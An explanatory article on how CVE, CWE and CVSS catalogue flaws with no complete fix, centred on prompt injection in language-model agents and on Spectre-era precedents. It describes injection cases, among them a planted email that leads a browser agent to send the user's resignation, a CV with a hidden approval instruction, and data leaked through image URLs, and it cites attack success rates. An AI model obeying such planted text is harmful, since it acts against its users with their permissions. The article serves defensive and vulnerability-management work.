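# How CVE, CWE and CVSS Catalogue and Score Vulnerability Classes That Cannot Be Patched

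## What CVE, CWE and CVSS record, and what it means for a flaw to be unpatchable

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) are three linked systems for recording security flaws in software and hardware. CVE gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number (the CVE ID) and a structured description (the CVE record). CWE catalogues the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities, and a CVE record normally points to one or more CWE entries. CVSS converts a vulnerability's properties, such as how an attacker reaches it and what it harms, into a severity number from 0 to 10, called the base score. MITRE, an American non-profit, acts as secretariat of the CVE Program and maintains CWE. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains CVSS.

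A hospital's IT department deciding which systems to update this week will often start from a list of CVE IDs sorted by CVSS score. This works best when each flaw is a discrete defect that a new version removes. Some flaws instead follow from how a technology is designed to work, so removing them means changing the design. Processors and network protocols have had such flaws. The language models behind chatbots and software agents have one in prompt injection, where text that a model reads makes it follow instructions its developer or user did not intend.

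### The life of an ordinary CVE

Suppose a supplier sells clinics appointment-booking software whose search box has an SQL injection flaw. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. The software pastes whatever the user types into an SQL command, so a user who types fragments of SQL can change the command and read other patients' records.

A researcher notices this and reports it to the supplier. Many suppliers are CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which the CVE Program authorises to assign CVE IDs within an agreed scope, often their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign an ID. If the vulnerability is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a body higher in the programme decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs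 another CNA to assign the ID.

The supplier's engineers reproduce the problem, find the line that builds the query and rewrite it as a parameterised query, so the software now sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the user's text separately as the value for the blank. The supplier ships the fix as version 7.3, then publishes an advisory and the CVE record. Under the rules, it should publish the record within 24 hours of disclosing the ID and must do so within 72. The record must identify at least one affected product and give the type or cause of the flaw, preferably as a CWE entry (here CWE-89, SQL injection). It should also list the fixed versions.

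The supplier can include a CVSS score in the CVE record. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, adds scores, weakness types and product data to some records. A flaw that exposes a clinic's whole database to anyone on the internet, without an account, will score in the upper part of the scale. The clinic's scanner compares the installed version with the affected versions, finds version 7.1 and opens a ticket. An administrator installs version 7.3, the scanner runs again, and the ticket closes.

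All of this assumes that the product has version numbers, so a scanner can check whether an installed copy is "before 7.3". It also assumes that the trigger is reproducible, so the same characters in the same search box leak the same records on the researcher's machine and on the supplier's. The cause must be in an identifiable piece of code, and that code must have an owner who can change it. Finally, the fix must be permanent. Once the parameterised query is in place, no other string can get through that search box, so the administrator can close the ticket.

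The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that ...", and requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition doesn't mention a fix, and the rules direct CNAs to assign IDs whether or not one is available, so a flaw without a remedy can still get an ID. The problem comes later, when a defender looks for a fixed version to install.

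### Four meanings of "unpatched"

A CVE record with no fixed version in it can describe four rather different situations, and discussions of AI security often run them together.

Usually the bug can be fixed but has not been patched yet. The supplier knows the fix, or could work it out, and the release is days or months away. Sometimes the patch is already out and the defender has not installed it. Waiting, with a temporary workaround, is reasonable. Under the CVE Program's rules, the CNA should update the record when the fix arrives.

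A flaw in an unsupported product may be just as easy to fix, but the supplier has stopped writing fixes, so the defender's remedy is to buy a different product. CNAs must attach the tag "unsupported-when-assigned" to a record that covers only unsupported products, and they may not treat the end of support itself as a vulnerability.

Cost is a separate obstacle to patching. If a factory controller's faulty code sits in read-only memory, engineers may know exactly what the code should be but have to replace every unit in the field to correct it. The supplier and its customers may decide for economic reasons to keep the controllers and put them behind a firewall, though a wave of attacks could change that decision.

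A design-level flaw with no known complete fix differs from all of these, because no supplier, whatever it spends, knows how to remove the flaw and still ship a product that does its job. When many products share this kind of flaw, it forms an unpatchable class. No known update removes every instance, though suppliers can block individual consequences, and a future discovery could make the class patchable. The line between these flaws and those that cost too much to fix is not entirely sharp. A supplier can always eliminate prompt injection by removing the language model or never giving it outside text, but the product would then lose most of what customers bought it for.

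### How prompt injection works

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The surrounding software assembles that sequence. This is the ordinary code that builds prompts, calls tools, shows output and enforces permissions. For an email assistant, the sequence might contain the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by the user's request and the text of twenty emails. Developers can put markers between these parts and train the model to give the system prompt more weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the training only gives the model a tendency to favour the system prompt, without enforcing a boundary between the parts.

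The comparison with databases comes from David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a parameterised query can guarantee that a value never runs as a command. A language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. In David C's example, a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs against a job description. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model may follow it.

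That is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later read. In direct injection, the person typing into the product supplies the hostile text. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the CWE entry for prompt injection, illustrates the direct kind with a web tool that takes two CWE numbers and asks a chatbot to explain the difference. A visitor who types an extra instruction after the second number gets pirate verse along with the explanation. MITRE suggests rejecting any input that doesn't have the form of a CWE number. This completely repairs that tool because ordinary code can check the form of legitimate input, which it can't do for an email or a web page.

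The two kinds also differ in whom they harm. A user who injects instructions directly may only be misusing their own session, but they may also extract secrets or reach systems they share with others. With indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker's instructions run with the user's permissions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. A model that OpenAI had trained to search for such attacks found it. A planted email sat in the user's inbox until the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email while working, treated it as authoritative and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection more narrowly, as only instructions from a third party,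 which excludes direct injection such as MITRE's pirate example.

Security specialists disagree about how new prompt injection is. Lecture slides from UT Austin group it with SQL injection and cross-site scripting as an old class of bug on a new surface. David C instead calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges on their behalf. David C argues that the language-model kind, unlike the classical kind, has no remedy. Both descriptions of the cause seem right, but they differ on the remedy. Because the CVE process ordinarily ends in a remedy, David C's distinction is more useful to anyone trying to apply that process to prompt injection.

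### How firmly the claim of "no reliable fix" stands

David C says only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, and the argument concerns current models. Writing about Atlas in the same month, OpenAI said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it to scams. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in browser tests against an adaptive attacker, but said that this was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

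In June 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, issued a report on the security of AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the report connects prompt injection to six of the ten categories in OWASP's list of agent risks. Help Net Security attributes the root cause to the architecture, which has no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier treats it as known that prevention is impossible in the general case, but adds that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

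The architectural argument that David C and OWASP rely on is strong, but it applies to how present models process text. It would not cover a future model with a separate, enforced channel for instructions. It also does not show how often attacks happen. OWASP again put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes the number of recorded incidents as relatively low.

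The best evidence on the other side is Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. That result depends on Auto Mode, which scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model sees it and separately blocks dangerous actions before they run. Without these layers, the attack success rate was 3.7%, higher than the 0.93% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5. These are Anthropic's own figures, and 129 scenarios is a small test. Even if they were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, and real attackers do not choose their attacks at random.

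Models also differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which Schneier quotes, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against Luna, a related OpenAI model. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, 15 of them would succeed about 38% of the time, so the lower observed figure suggests that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Making 15 attempts still raised the attacker's chance of success more than sixfold, whereas repeating the old attack on the clinic's repaired search box doesn't make it any more likely to work.

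The failure rate also depends on how the hostile text reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by OpenAI's automated attacker, and more often when the hostile text came through tools and outside content. A low failure rate in a chat window is therefore poor evidence that an agent that reads email is safe.

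On 27 August 2026, Willison (2026) drew attention to researcher Johann Rehberger's claim that an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, succeeds 80% of the time with Opus 5 and auto mode on. This is one researcher's claim about a different product from the one in the browser tests, so it does not refute the zero recorded there. It does suggest that testing a fixed set of scenarios provides little assurance against someone who sets out to find a way round the defences. The claim that nobody has a complete fix for the model still stands, although the same evidence shows that defences have some effect.

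### Restricting what injected text can do

A serious reply to all this is that defenders should stop asking whether anyone can fix the model. A clinic, for example, wants its patient records to stay inside the clinic. If the records could not leave, it matters little whether a planted sentence briefly confused a model.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filters for hostile input usually miss fully developed attacks, which now resemble ordinary business correspondence. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked in half of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI therefore recommends treating the agent like a customer-service worker whom some callers will deceive. The employer caps the refunds the worker can issue, which limits the loss when a caller deceives the worker. An attack needs a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (an action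 that becomes dangerous in the wrong context), and a designer can break the link between them. For example, ChatGPT checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and if so, either shows it to the user for confirmation or blocks it.

Other designs apply the same idea more strictly. Help Net Security describes Willison's "lethal trifecta" as the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent may have only two of these unless a human approves its actions. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft's FIDES uses information-flow control to prevent indirect injection deterministically. Software that uses information-flow control labels each piece of data by its origin, applies that label to anything derived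 from the data, and refuses certain actions when the label is "untrusted".

Under one such rule, once an email assistant has opened a message from outside, the surrounding software lets it send mail only to addresses that the user typed. A planted instruction can still spoil the assistant's summary or put something foolish in a message to a colleague, but no wording can make the assistant email tax documents to a stranger, because the code that checks the address does not rely on the model. For that one harm, the rule gives the same kind of assurance as a parameterised query.

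The assurance covers only the harms that the designer thought of. Such safeguards also make an agent less useful, because people want it to act on what it reads. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges trade-offs with usability and user friction. David C recommends deterministic safeguards of this sort, but still advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

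The software that restricts an agent can also have bugs, and Help Net Security describes two in coding agents. In Cursor (CVE-2026-22708), a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because the agent ran those commands without asking anyone. In OpenAI's Codex CLI (CVE-2025-59532), the agent's output could redefine the boundary of the sandbox that was supposed to contain it. Both bugs have CVE IDs, and both are in the software around the model, which a supplier can correct in a new version. The model would still be susceptible to planted text after such a correction, and it is much less clear whether that susceptibility can have its own CVE ID.

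## How the CVE rules decide whether a design flaw gets an identifier, and how many

The bugs in Cursor and Codex CLI were easy cases for a CVE ID, because each was in code that a supplier could correct. A CNA must apply version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's CNA Operational Rules to decide whether a model's susceptibility to planted text can also have an ID. The CVE Board, which governs the programme, approved this version on 20 August 2026, and it took effect five days later. The rules have no separate procedure for design-level flaws. The CNA decides whether the issue is a vulnerability, then whether to assign an ID, and then how many IDs it needs.

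The rules distinguish what a CNA "must" do from what it "should" do (a recommendation) and "may" do (a free choice). Most of the rules that apply to design-level flaws are recommendations, so two CNAs can both follow them carefully and reach different decisions about the same flaw.

Suppose a supplier sells an email assistant that summarises a user's inbox, answers questions about it and drafts replies. The supplier is the CNA for its own products, and the assistant runs on a language model that the supplier rents from another company. The supplier receives three reports. One researcher has found that a planted email can make the assistant add to its answer an image whose web address contains text from private messages. The app fetches the image automatically, which sends the text to the attacker's server. Another researcher has found a phrasing that gets past the supplier's filter for injections.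 A third has made the assistant insult its user in the morning summary.

### Deciding whether the issue is a vulnerability

The definition of a vulnerability in section 4.1 covers exploitable weaknesses and also conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Since behaviours count, a CNA does not have to point to a faulty line of code, which nobody can do for a model that follows a planted instruction. The policy can be implicit, so the supplier need not have written it down. Users and the supplier of the email assistant both assume that strangers may not read the inbox, and the image leak violates that assumption.

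Under Rule 4.1.2, CNAs should not call something a vulnerability if it has no security impact, such as greater access for an attacker, reduced availability of the target or another breach of security policy. The image leak clearly has a security impact, because it lets the attacker read messages that were out of reach before. The insult does not, because its author gains no access, the assistant keeps working, and the user has only read something unpleasant. By the same reasoning, the pirate verse in MITRE's example would not get a CVE ID by itself.

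An attacker could use the same control over the output to do real damage. If the planted email made the summary omit a bank's fraud warning, it would corrupt information the user relies on, and a CNA could reasonably call that a loss of integrity. If the assistant sent the insult to a customer, the breach would be the unauthorised message, whatever its tone. In August 2024, the CVE Board's AI working group was still asking whether poor-quality output from an AI product deserved a CVE record (CVE Board, 2024). Rule 4.1.2 largely answers that question without any special provision for AI, since bad output counts only when someone can use it to break security.

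The filter evasion comes under rule 4.1.6, which the Board clarified in the 2026 version. CNAs should not treat the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. A malware scanner is one such technique. Its buyers know that some malicious files will get through, and assigning a CVE ID to each one would fill the catalogue without identifying anything to repair. A classifier that looks for hidden instructions in email is imperfect in the same way, so on a plain reading a new phrasing that evades it does not get an ID.

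The rule introduces two exceptions with "for example", so there may be others. The first is a specific vulnerability in how a supplier implemented the technique. If the assistant's filter scanned the body of each email but skipped the attachments, that would be an ordinary, fixable bug. The second is a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective", but the rule sets no threshold for this. Johann Rehberger claims that the defence in Claude Code fails four times in five, which looks ineffective. A CNA could reply that every filter fails against a patient attacker, and that this is what "inherently imperfect" means.

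Rule 4.1.6 covers only the act of getting past the defence. If the phrasing that evades the filter also lets an attacker read the user's mail, the CNA should judge that leak on its own merits, just as it judged the image leak. A supplier that closes the report because nobody expected the filter to be perfect has not addressed the leak. The supplier's promises may also matter, because section 4.4 lists the violation of a security "policy or claim" among the matters for a CNA's judgement. If a supplier advertises an assistant as immune to prompt injection, researchers can cite a successful injection as a violation of that claim.

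Default settings can also turn a design choice into a vulnerability. Under rule 4.1.3, CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation or leads to surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. An assistant that loads images from any address by default would probably qualify, though CNAs may excuse a default that is widely known and consistently well documented. If the supplier ships the assistant with image loading off and an administrator turns it on despite clear documentation, CNAs should not call the result a vulnerability. A supplier can therefore avoid most CVE IDs for a risky feature by shipping it switched off with a clear warning.

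Flooding is the closest parallel to an unpatchable class in this part of the rules. Any server that accepts connections can receive too many. Under rule 4.1.5, CNAs should not treat such brute-force attacks as vulnerabilities, but they may treat a product's lack of common defences against flooding as one. The rule does not extend to prompt injection, but the same approach would leave the model's susceptibility without an ID and allow one for an assistant's lack of protections that its competitors had.

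Rule 4.1.13 also allows CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities, or new types of vulnerability, when technology or attitudes change. Its examples are cryptographic algorithms that faster computers made insecure and protocols that send data as plain text, which engineers used to accept. The products had not changed in either case. Prompt injection fits this pattern fairly well. When chatbots only produced text, the fact that users could persuade them to ignore their instructions was mostly a curiosity. Once suppliers connected models to inboxes, attackers could use the same behaviour to steal mail. However, the rule uses the word "may", so no CNA has to accept this argument.

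### Deciding whether to number it

A CNA should assign an ID if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the vulnerability is public or soon will be, and the product is within the CNA's scope. It should also disclose and assign an ID to any vulnerability that could cause significant harm or that requires other people to act. When the CVE Program announced the rewritten rules in 2024, it left each CNA to decide what "significant harm" means.

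The supplier of the email assistant cannot refuse an ID just because the product uses AI. Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs from basing a decision solely on the type of technology, and lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among its examples. But the supplier may still refuse an ID for the insult because it has no security impact, and a supplier that dislikes numbering AI flaws can usually find a similar reason. A flaw also does not qualify for an ID just because it is in a language model.

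The CVE Board tested the draft rules on AI before adopting them. After the VulnCon security conference in spring 2024, participants in a Board workshop discussed which example AI flaws should get a CVE ID. According to the Board's notes, they concluded that nothing prevented CNAs from assigning IDs to vulnerabilities in large language models. That made such vulnerabilities eligible in principle but did not define what counts as a vulnerability in a model, and NVIDIA argues that CVE IDs should generally be limited to applications and frameworks.

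Under rule 4.2.7, a vulnerability can also get a CVE ID when it has no complete remedy. But CNAs should not assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. If a bank built the same email assistant for its own staff, with the same image leak, the leak would normally get no CVE ID.

Under rule 4.4.3, if the CNA still cannot make a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign an ID. The stated reason is that an ID lets people identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue, so an ID assigned on this basis is weak evidence that a product is defective. Under rule 4.4.4, if a consensus forms around such an issue, the CVE Program must consider whether and how to update its rules. Scattered decisions about prompt injection could become general policy this way.

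A supplier has more power to confirm a vulnerability than to deny one. Under rule 4.1.1, other CNAs should accept a supplier's finding that its product has a vulnerability, but no matching rule covers a finding that it has none. A refusal can be referred to a higher body only if the flaw is public. If the flaw is not yet public and the supplier's CNA denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to use the dispute procedure. Under the 2026 version of the rules, a dispute is no longer needed when the supplier accepts that the vulnerability exists but prefers not to assign it an ID. A researcher who is also a CNA with suitable scope may then assign the ID or ask a CNA of last resort, which handles products outside other CNAs' scope, to assign it.

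A published CVE record can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. The CVE Board (2025) discussed in October how to handle records that stay disputed permanently. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives make final rulings. Others preferred to keep both sides' views in the record and let users decide based on their own circumstances. Permanent disputes seem likely for prompt injection, because a supplier and a researcher can agree on everything the assistant did and still disagree about whether the supplier ever promised that it would behave differently.

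### Counting vulnerabilities by what a supplier can fix separately

A researcher could probably write forty differently worded emails that make the assistant leak messages through an image. To decide whether vulnerabilities are separate, the CVE Program's rule 4.1.9 recommends testing whether they are Independently Fixable, meaning that a supplier can fix one without fixing the other. CNAs should give different IDs to different, Independently Fixable vulnerabilities (rule 4.2.11), but assign a single ID if they are uncertain whether two issues are Independently Fixable (rule 4.2.12). This test replaced counting by type of vulnerability, which would presumably have put every prompt injection in one product under one number. The CVE Program (2016) proposed the change in a draft for comment.

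The number of IDs for the forty emails depends on what the CNA regards as a fix. If the supplier adds each phrasing to a blocklist, it can fix each one separately, and a literal reading of the rules produces forty IDs. If it stops the app from loading images from unknown addresses, all forty emails fail together and there is one vulnerability. One is the better count, because a blocklist is the kind of imperfect detection that rule 4.1.6 sets aside, and a phrasing that gets round it is therefore not a separate vulnerability.

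Rule 4.1.10 supports the same count. When interdependent conditions cause a vulnerability, CNAs should treat them as one vulnerability. The rule's example is a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) that occurs only when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, which is called an integer overflow. The email assistant leaks messages only when the model obeys the planted text and the app loads the image, so the model's part in the leak gets no ID of its own. If the assistant also leaked messages by fetching previews of web links, and the supplier had to change different code to stop that leak, the two leaks would be Independently Fixable and should have two IDs.

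The test is much harder to apply to the model itself. Suppose the same model obeys planted text in French emails and in spreadsheet cells. Nobody knows how to fix either problem completely, so nobody can tell whether a fix for one would also fix the other. Under rule 4.2.12, a CNA that is uncertain in this way should assign one ID for both. The same reasoning applies to every other form of the model's susceptibility to planted text.

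Organisations also use the test for different purposes. In the rules it separates one vulnerability from another, and section 4.4 leaves its interpretation to the CNA's judgement. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for software connected with the Erlang programming language, requires it for getting an ID at all. Under its checklist, a change in the affected product itself must be able to address the issue, without depending on external factors. HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes, also lists the test among the criteria each flaw must meet. The image leak qualifies on any of these readings. But the supplier cannot repair a model it rents, so the assistant's general openness to planted text would probably never get an ID under the Foundation's checklist, whatever harm it caused.

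*The CVE program's new rules* (2024), from the code-scanning company Semgrep, calls the test's definition too vague to be useful in practice. Its example is a flaw in a protocol that many products use. An update to the protocol might fix all of them in principle, but in reality each supplier may have to write its own fix. The same problem arises with models. A developer might one day release a model that resists all planted text, and every assistant could switch to it, but until then each supplier has to protect its own assistant.

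Products that share vulnerable code share an ID. Under rule 4.2.13, CNAs must not assign more than one ID if the email assistant and a competitor display images with the same open-source component and the flaw is in that component. If each company wrote its own code, or the CNA cannot tell whether they share code, each product should get its own ID. If the flaw is upstream, as in a shared component, the supplier must notify the component's maker and, if that maker is a CNA, give it the first opportunity to assign an ID.

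This rule is hard to apply to models. Two assistants that rent the same model use the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine the model's output. The rules do not define code, so a CNA would have to decide whether weights count as code. If they do, all assistants that use the model share a single ID for its susceptibility. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate IDs.

Partial repairs make the count even less reliable. If the supplier restricts image loading to a list of trusted sites, and a researcher then finds that one of those sites forwards requests to any address, rule 4.2.8 says the CNA may treat the remaining gap as a new vulnerability and may assign a new ID or keep using the old one. A supplier that assigns a new ID after each of four incomplete repairs will end up with five, while a competitor with the same history may have one. The totals therefore reflect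 the suppliers' numbering habits more than their products. Rule 4.1.14 recommends that CNAs explain how their IDs and fixes relate where this is useful, which would help customers compare the records properly.

### When the flaw comes from another product

Rule 4.2.14 comes closest to addressing design flaws directly. It applies when a product is vulnerable because it uses the functionality or specification of another product. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, CNAs must assign an ID to each known vulnerable implementation. If there is no secure way, they must assign a single ID. If they are uncertain, they should assign a separate ID to each known vulnerable implementation.

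This seems to be based on who made the mistake. Every supplier that failed to use an available secure method made its own error and has its own repair to make. If no secure method exists, the suppliers did nothing wrong individually, and the flaw belongs to the technology they all used.

CNAs have not found the distinction easy to apply. Semgrep compares two flaws in HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate. One received a single ID for the protocol, while the other received dozens of IDs for individual products and none for the protocol. Yet neither flaw affected every use of HTTP/2, and no single fix removed either. Both flaws predate the current wording, but Semgrep found the 2024 text, which is the same as today's, no clearer about what "a secure way" means.

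The rule does not mention language models, and applying it to prompt injection is an unofficial interpretation. In the most natural reading, the email assistant is the vulnerable product, the rented model is the other product, and the model's ability to follow instructions in text is the functionality. In a hypothetical market, 200 email assistants run on five different models, and every assistant is vulnerable to planted emails.

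If a secure way of using a model exists, it probably consists of restrictions on what the assistant can do, such as the limit on outgoing addresses. Each of the 200 suppliers could have applied these restrictions and did not, so CNAs must assign 200 IDs. If ten of the suppliers inherited the fault from one shared component, those ten share one ID under rule 4.2.13, and the total falls to 191. Each record can describe a specific error and, in time, name a version that corrects it.

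If no secure way exists, the 200 become a single ID, though it is not obvious what that ID would cover. The rule refers to "another Product", and five models are five products, so a strict reading gives five IDs. To assign one ID to prompt injection as a whole, a CNA would have to treat the way all these models process text as a common specification, comparable to HTTP/2. That would be a rather generous reading of the rule, because no standards body wrote such a specification and no supplier is responsible for it.

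If the CNA is uncertain whether a secure way exists to use the model, it should assign a separate ID to each known vulnerable assistant, so the total could again reach 200. The CNA can easily defend being uncertain while suppliers can block particular harms but cannot fix the model. No one has an obvious incentive to assign a single ID, either. The model's developer would often have the first opportunity, but it would have to announce that customers cannot use its product securely.

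The number of IDs can range from one to 200, depending on what "a secure way" means. Extreme readings of the phrase make the rule useless. If withholding all outside text from the model counts, a secure way always exists and the provision for a single ID never applies. If "secure" means that no planted sentence can ever influence the model, no present model can be used securely, and even a careless supplier can blame the technology. A more sensible test would be whether a supplier can use the model securely and still sell a product that does its job.

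This question is much easier to answer for one harm at a time, which the rule allows because it starts from a particular vulnerability, not a whole technology. An assistant can prevent the image leak by not loading images from arbitrary addresses, so each assistant that does load them should have its own ID. The missing fraud warning has no known fix, because ordinary code cannot check whether a summary is faithful to the emails, and no known method lets a model summarise strangers' mail without some risk that a stranger will influence the summary. If a CNA considers the missing warning a vulnerability at all, it belongs under the ID for the model. The same assistant could then have ordinary CVE IDs for its leaks and share a model-level ID with its competitors for its unreliable summaries.

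Rule 4.2.14 also requires two products. A company that trains its own model and sells it only as part of its own email assistant has one product, so the ordinary counting rules apply. The same flaw could therefore get a different number of IDs depending on whether the supplier builds its model or rents one.

The instruction for a CNA in doubt changes from one rule to the next:

| What the CNA is unsure about | Rule | What it should do |
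|---|---|---|
| Whether the issue is a vulnerability | 4.4.3 | Assign an ID |
| Whether two issues are Independently Fixable | 4.2.12 | Assign one ID |
| Whether several products share the vulnerable code | 4.2.13 | Assign separate IDs |
| Whether there is a secure way to use another product | 4.2.14 | Assign separate IDs to the known vulnerable implementations |

A CNA may well have all four doubts about prompt injection. These defaults then tend to produce one ID for each vulnerable product, because a CNA in doubt merges issues within a product and gives different products separate IDs.

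### The AI Working Group's draft playbook

The CVE Program has spent several years on more specific guidance. Speakers from NVIDIA and Microsoft told the CVE Board (2023) that developers can stop most attacks on machine learning in the application that uses the model. Attendees also heard that CNAs might not know they could already request IDs for AI flaws. The AI Working Group grew out of discussions after the workshop in spring 2024. By August the group was asking, among other things, how to describe the affected versions of an AI service that its supplier updates at least daily. The 2026 rules partly address this by letting a record identify an affected product by dates as well as by version numbers.

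In December a member told the CVE Board (2024) that the matter was urgent because outside organisations might otherwise decide the scope of CVE for AI, and do so inconsistently. The group had prepared a survey on what is "CVE-able" in AI. In January the CVE Board (2025) heard that the group was drafting a document on when AI flaws should get CVE IDs. The Board would review the document, and once there was consensus the programme would use it in its messages to CNAs. Members also wanted a blog post explaining the group's findings, so that formal guidance would not come as a surprise.

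The document became a "playbook", and its schedule slipped. According to the CVE Program (2025), the group planned to review a first draft and a proposal for AI tags on CVE records on 12 May. Later CVE Board minutes (2025) give 7 July as the expected date for the draft. By then the group had also compiled a sample of existing AI-related CVE records to share with the people working on CWE and CVSS.

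The fullest account of the draft playbook is in the minutes of the CVE Board's meeting of 1 October 2025. The playbook was for organisations that release products containing AI, and aimed to clarify when a flaw in such a product should get a CVE ID. It covered prompt injection and bugs in model deserialisation, where software loads a saved model from a file and a malicious file can sometimes run code. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The minutes do not include the test the draft set for prompt injection. But if most of the problems are in applications, most of the IDs should go to applications too. Rule 4.2.14 leads to the same result when there is a secure way to use the model.

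The Board discussed the need for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. In the email assistant case, the model's tendency to obey planted text is a weakness, the image leak is a vulnerability, and the forty emails are exploits. Such guidance would settle many disputes about how many vulnerabilities to count. It would help less with the corrupted summary, where hardly anything separates the model's weakness from the harm to the user.

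In October 2025 the Board had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and it appears to be still unpublished a year later. The revision history of the 2026 rules lists no change specific to AI products, and the rules do not mention an AI tag. The programme's public work on AI has focused on the use of AI to find bugs. The CVE Program (2026) reported that the main concerns at its July 2026 forum were the growing number of reports, their uneven quality and the shortage of people to fix what AI tools find.

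Similar concerns lie behind the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial that would allow leading AI companies to assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities they discover in other suppliers' products. A company in the pilot may not assign an ID to a vulnerability in a product whose supplier is already a CNA, and it must give any other supplier 72 hours to choose a CNA of its own. It also may not assign an ID if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no real-world security relevance. An AI company that found the image leak would therefore have to let the email assistant's supplier assign the ID.

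## How earlier design flaws in hardware and protocols were numbered and scored

CNAs were assigning CVE IDs to design flaws long before language models were connected to email. Between 2009 and 2025, they numbered flaws that no ordinary update could remove in processors, memory chips, a cryptographic algorithm and two network protocols, and they counted these flaws in quite different ways. Those decisions do not bind CNAs today. The CVE Program also forbids applying rule changes retroactively, so old IDs stay in the catalogue even where the current rules would produce a different count. The precedents are still useful because defenders have experience with the results of each way of counting.

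### Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need and running them early. If a prediction is wrong, or a permission check finishes too late, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker who times memory reads can use those traces to reconstruct data they aren't allowed to read.

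CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018), a notice from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sorts the attacks into three variants. The two Spectre variants are CVE-2017-5753, in which the processor runs instructions before it has finished checking that an array index is valid, and CVE-2017-5715, in which it mispredicts where the program will jump next. The third variant, Meltdown, is CVE-2017-5754. All three attacks depend on the processor running instructions early, but none of the three IDs covers that practice itself.

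The two Spectre variants pass the Independently Fixable test because engineers block them by different means. MITRE's *CWE-1420*, the CWE entry for this kind of leak, describes masks that Linux developers insert by hand to keep a mispredicted read within bounds, which helps against CVE-2017-5753. For mispredicted jumps, a compiler can replace the affected instructions with a sequence called a retpoline. A supplier can apply either fix without the other, though the underlying behaviour remains. The same is true of the email assistant, whose supplier could stop the image leak without stopping the leak through link previews.

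The flaw received moderate scores. Red Hat's *CVE-2017-5753* lists 5.6 from NVD and 5.5 from Red Hat, a Linux supplier. The scores are close because two disagreements almost cancel out. NVD judged the attack complex and thought its harm spread beyond the vulnerable component, while Red Hat judged the attack simple and thought the harm was confined to that component. If NVD had agreed with Red Hat only about complexity, its score would have been 6.5, and if it had agreed only about the spread of harm, 4.7. Neither score reflects how many processors had the flaw, because a base score measures the harm from exploiting one system.

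For more than six years, a tool that read only the CVE record would have found no score. In the public vulnerability database GCVE (2018), the version of the record last updated in September 2024 has no CVSS data, while the version from 28 May 2026 includes the 5.6. GCVE also shows a 5.6 in the current record for the other Spectre variant.

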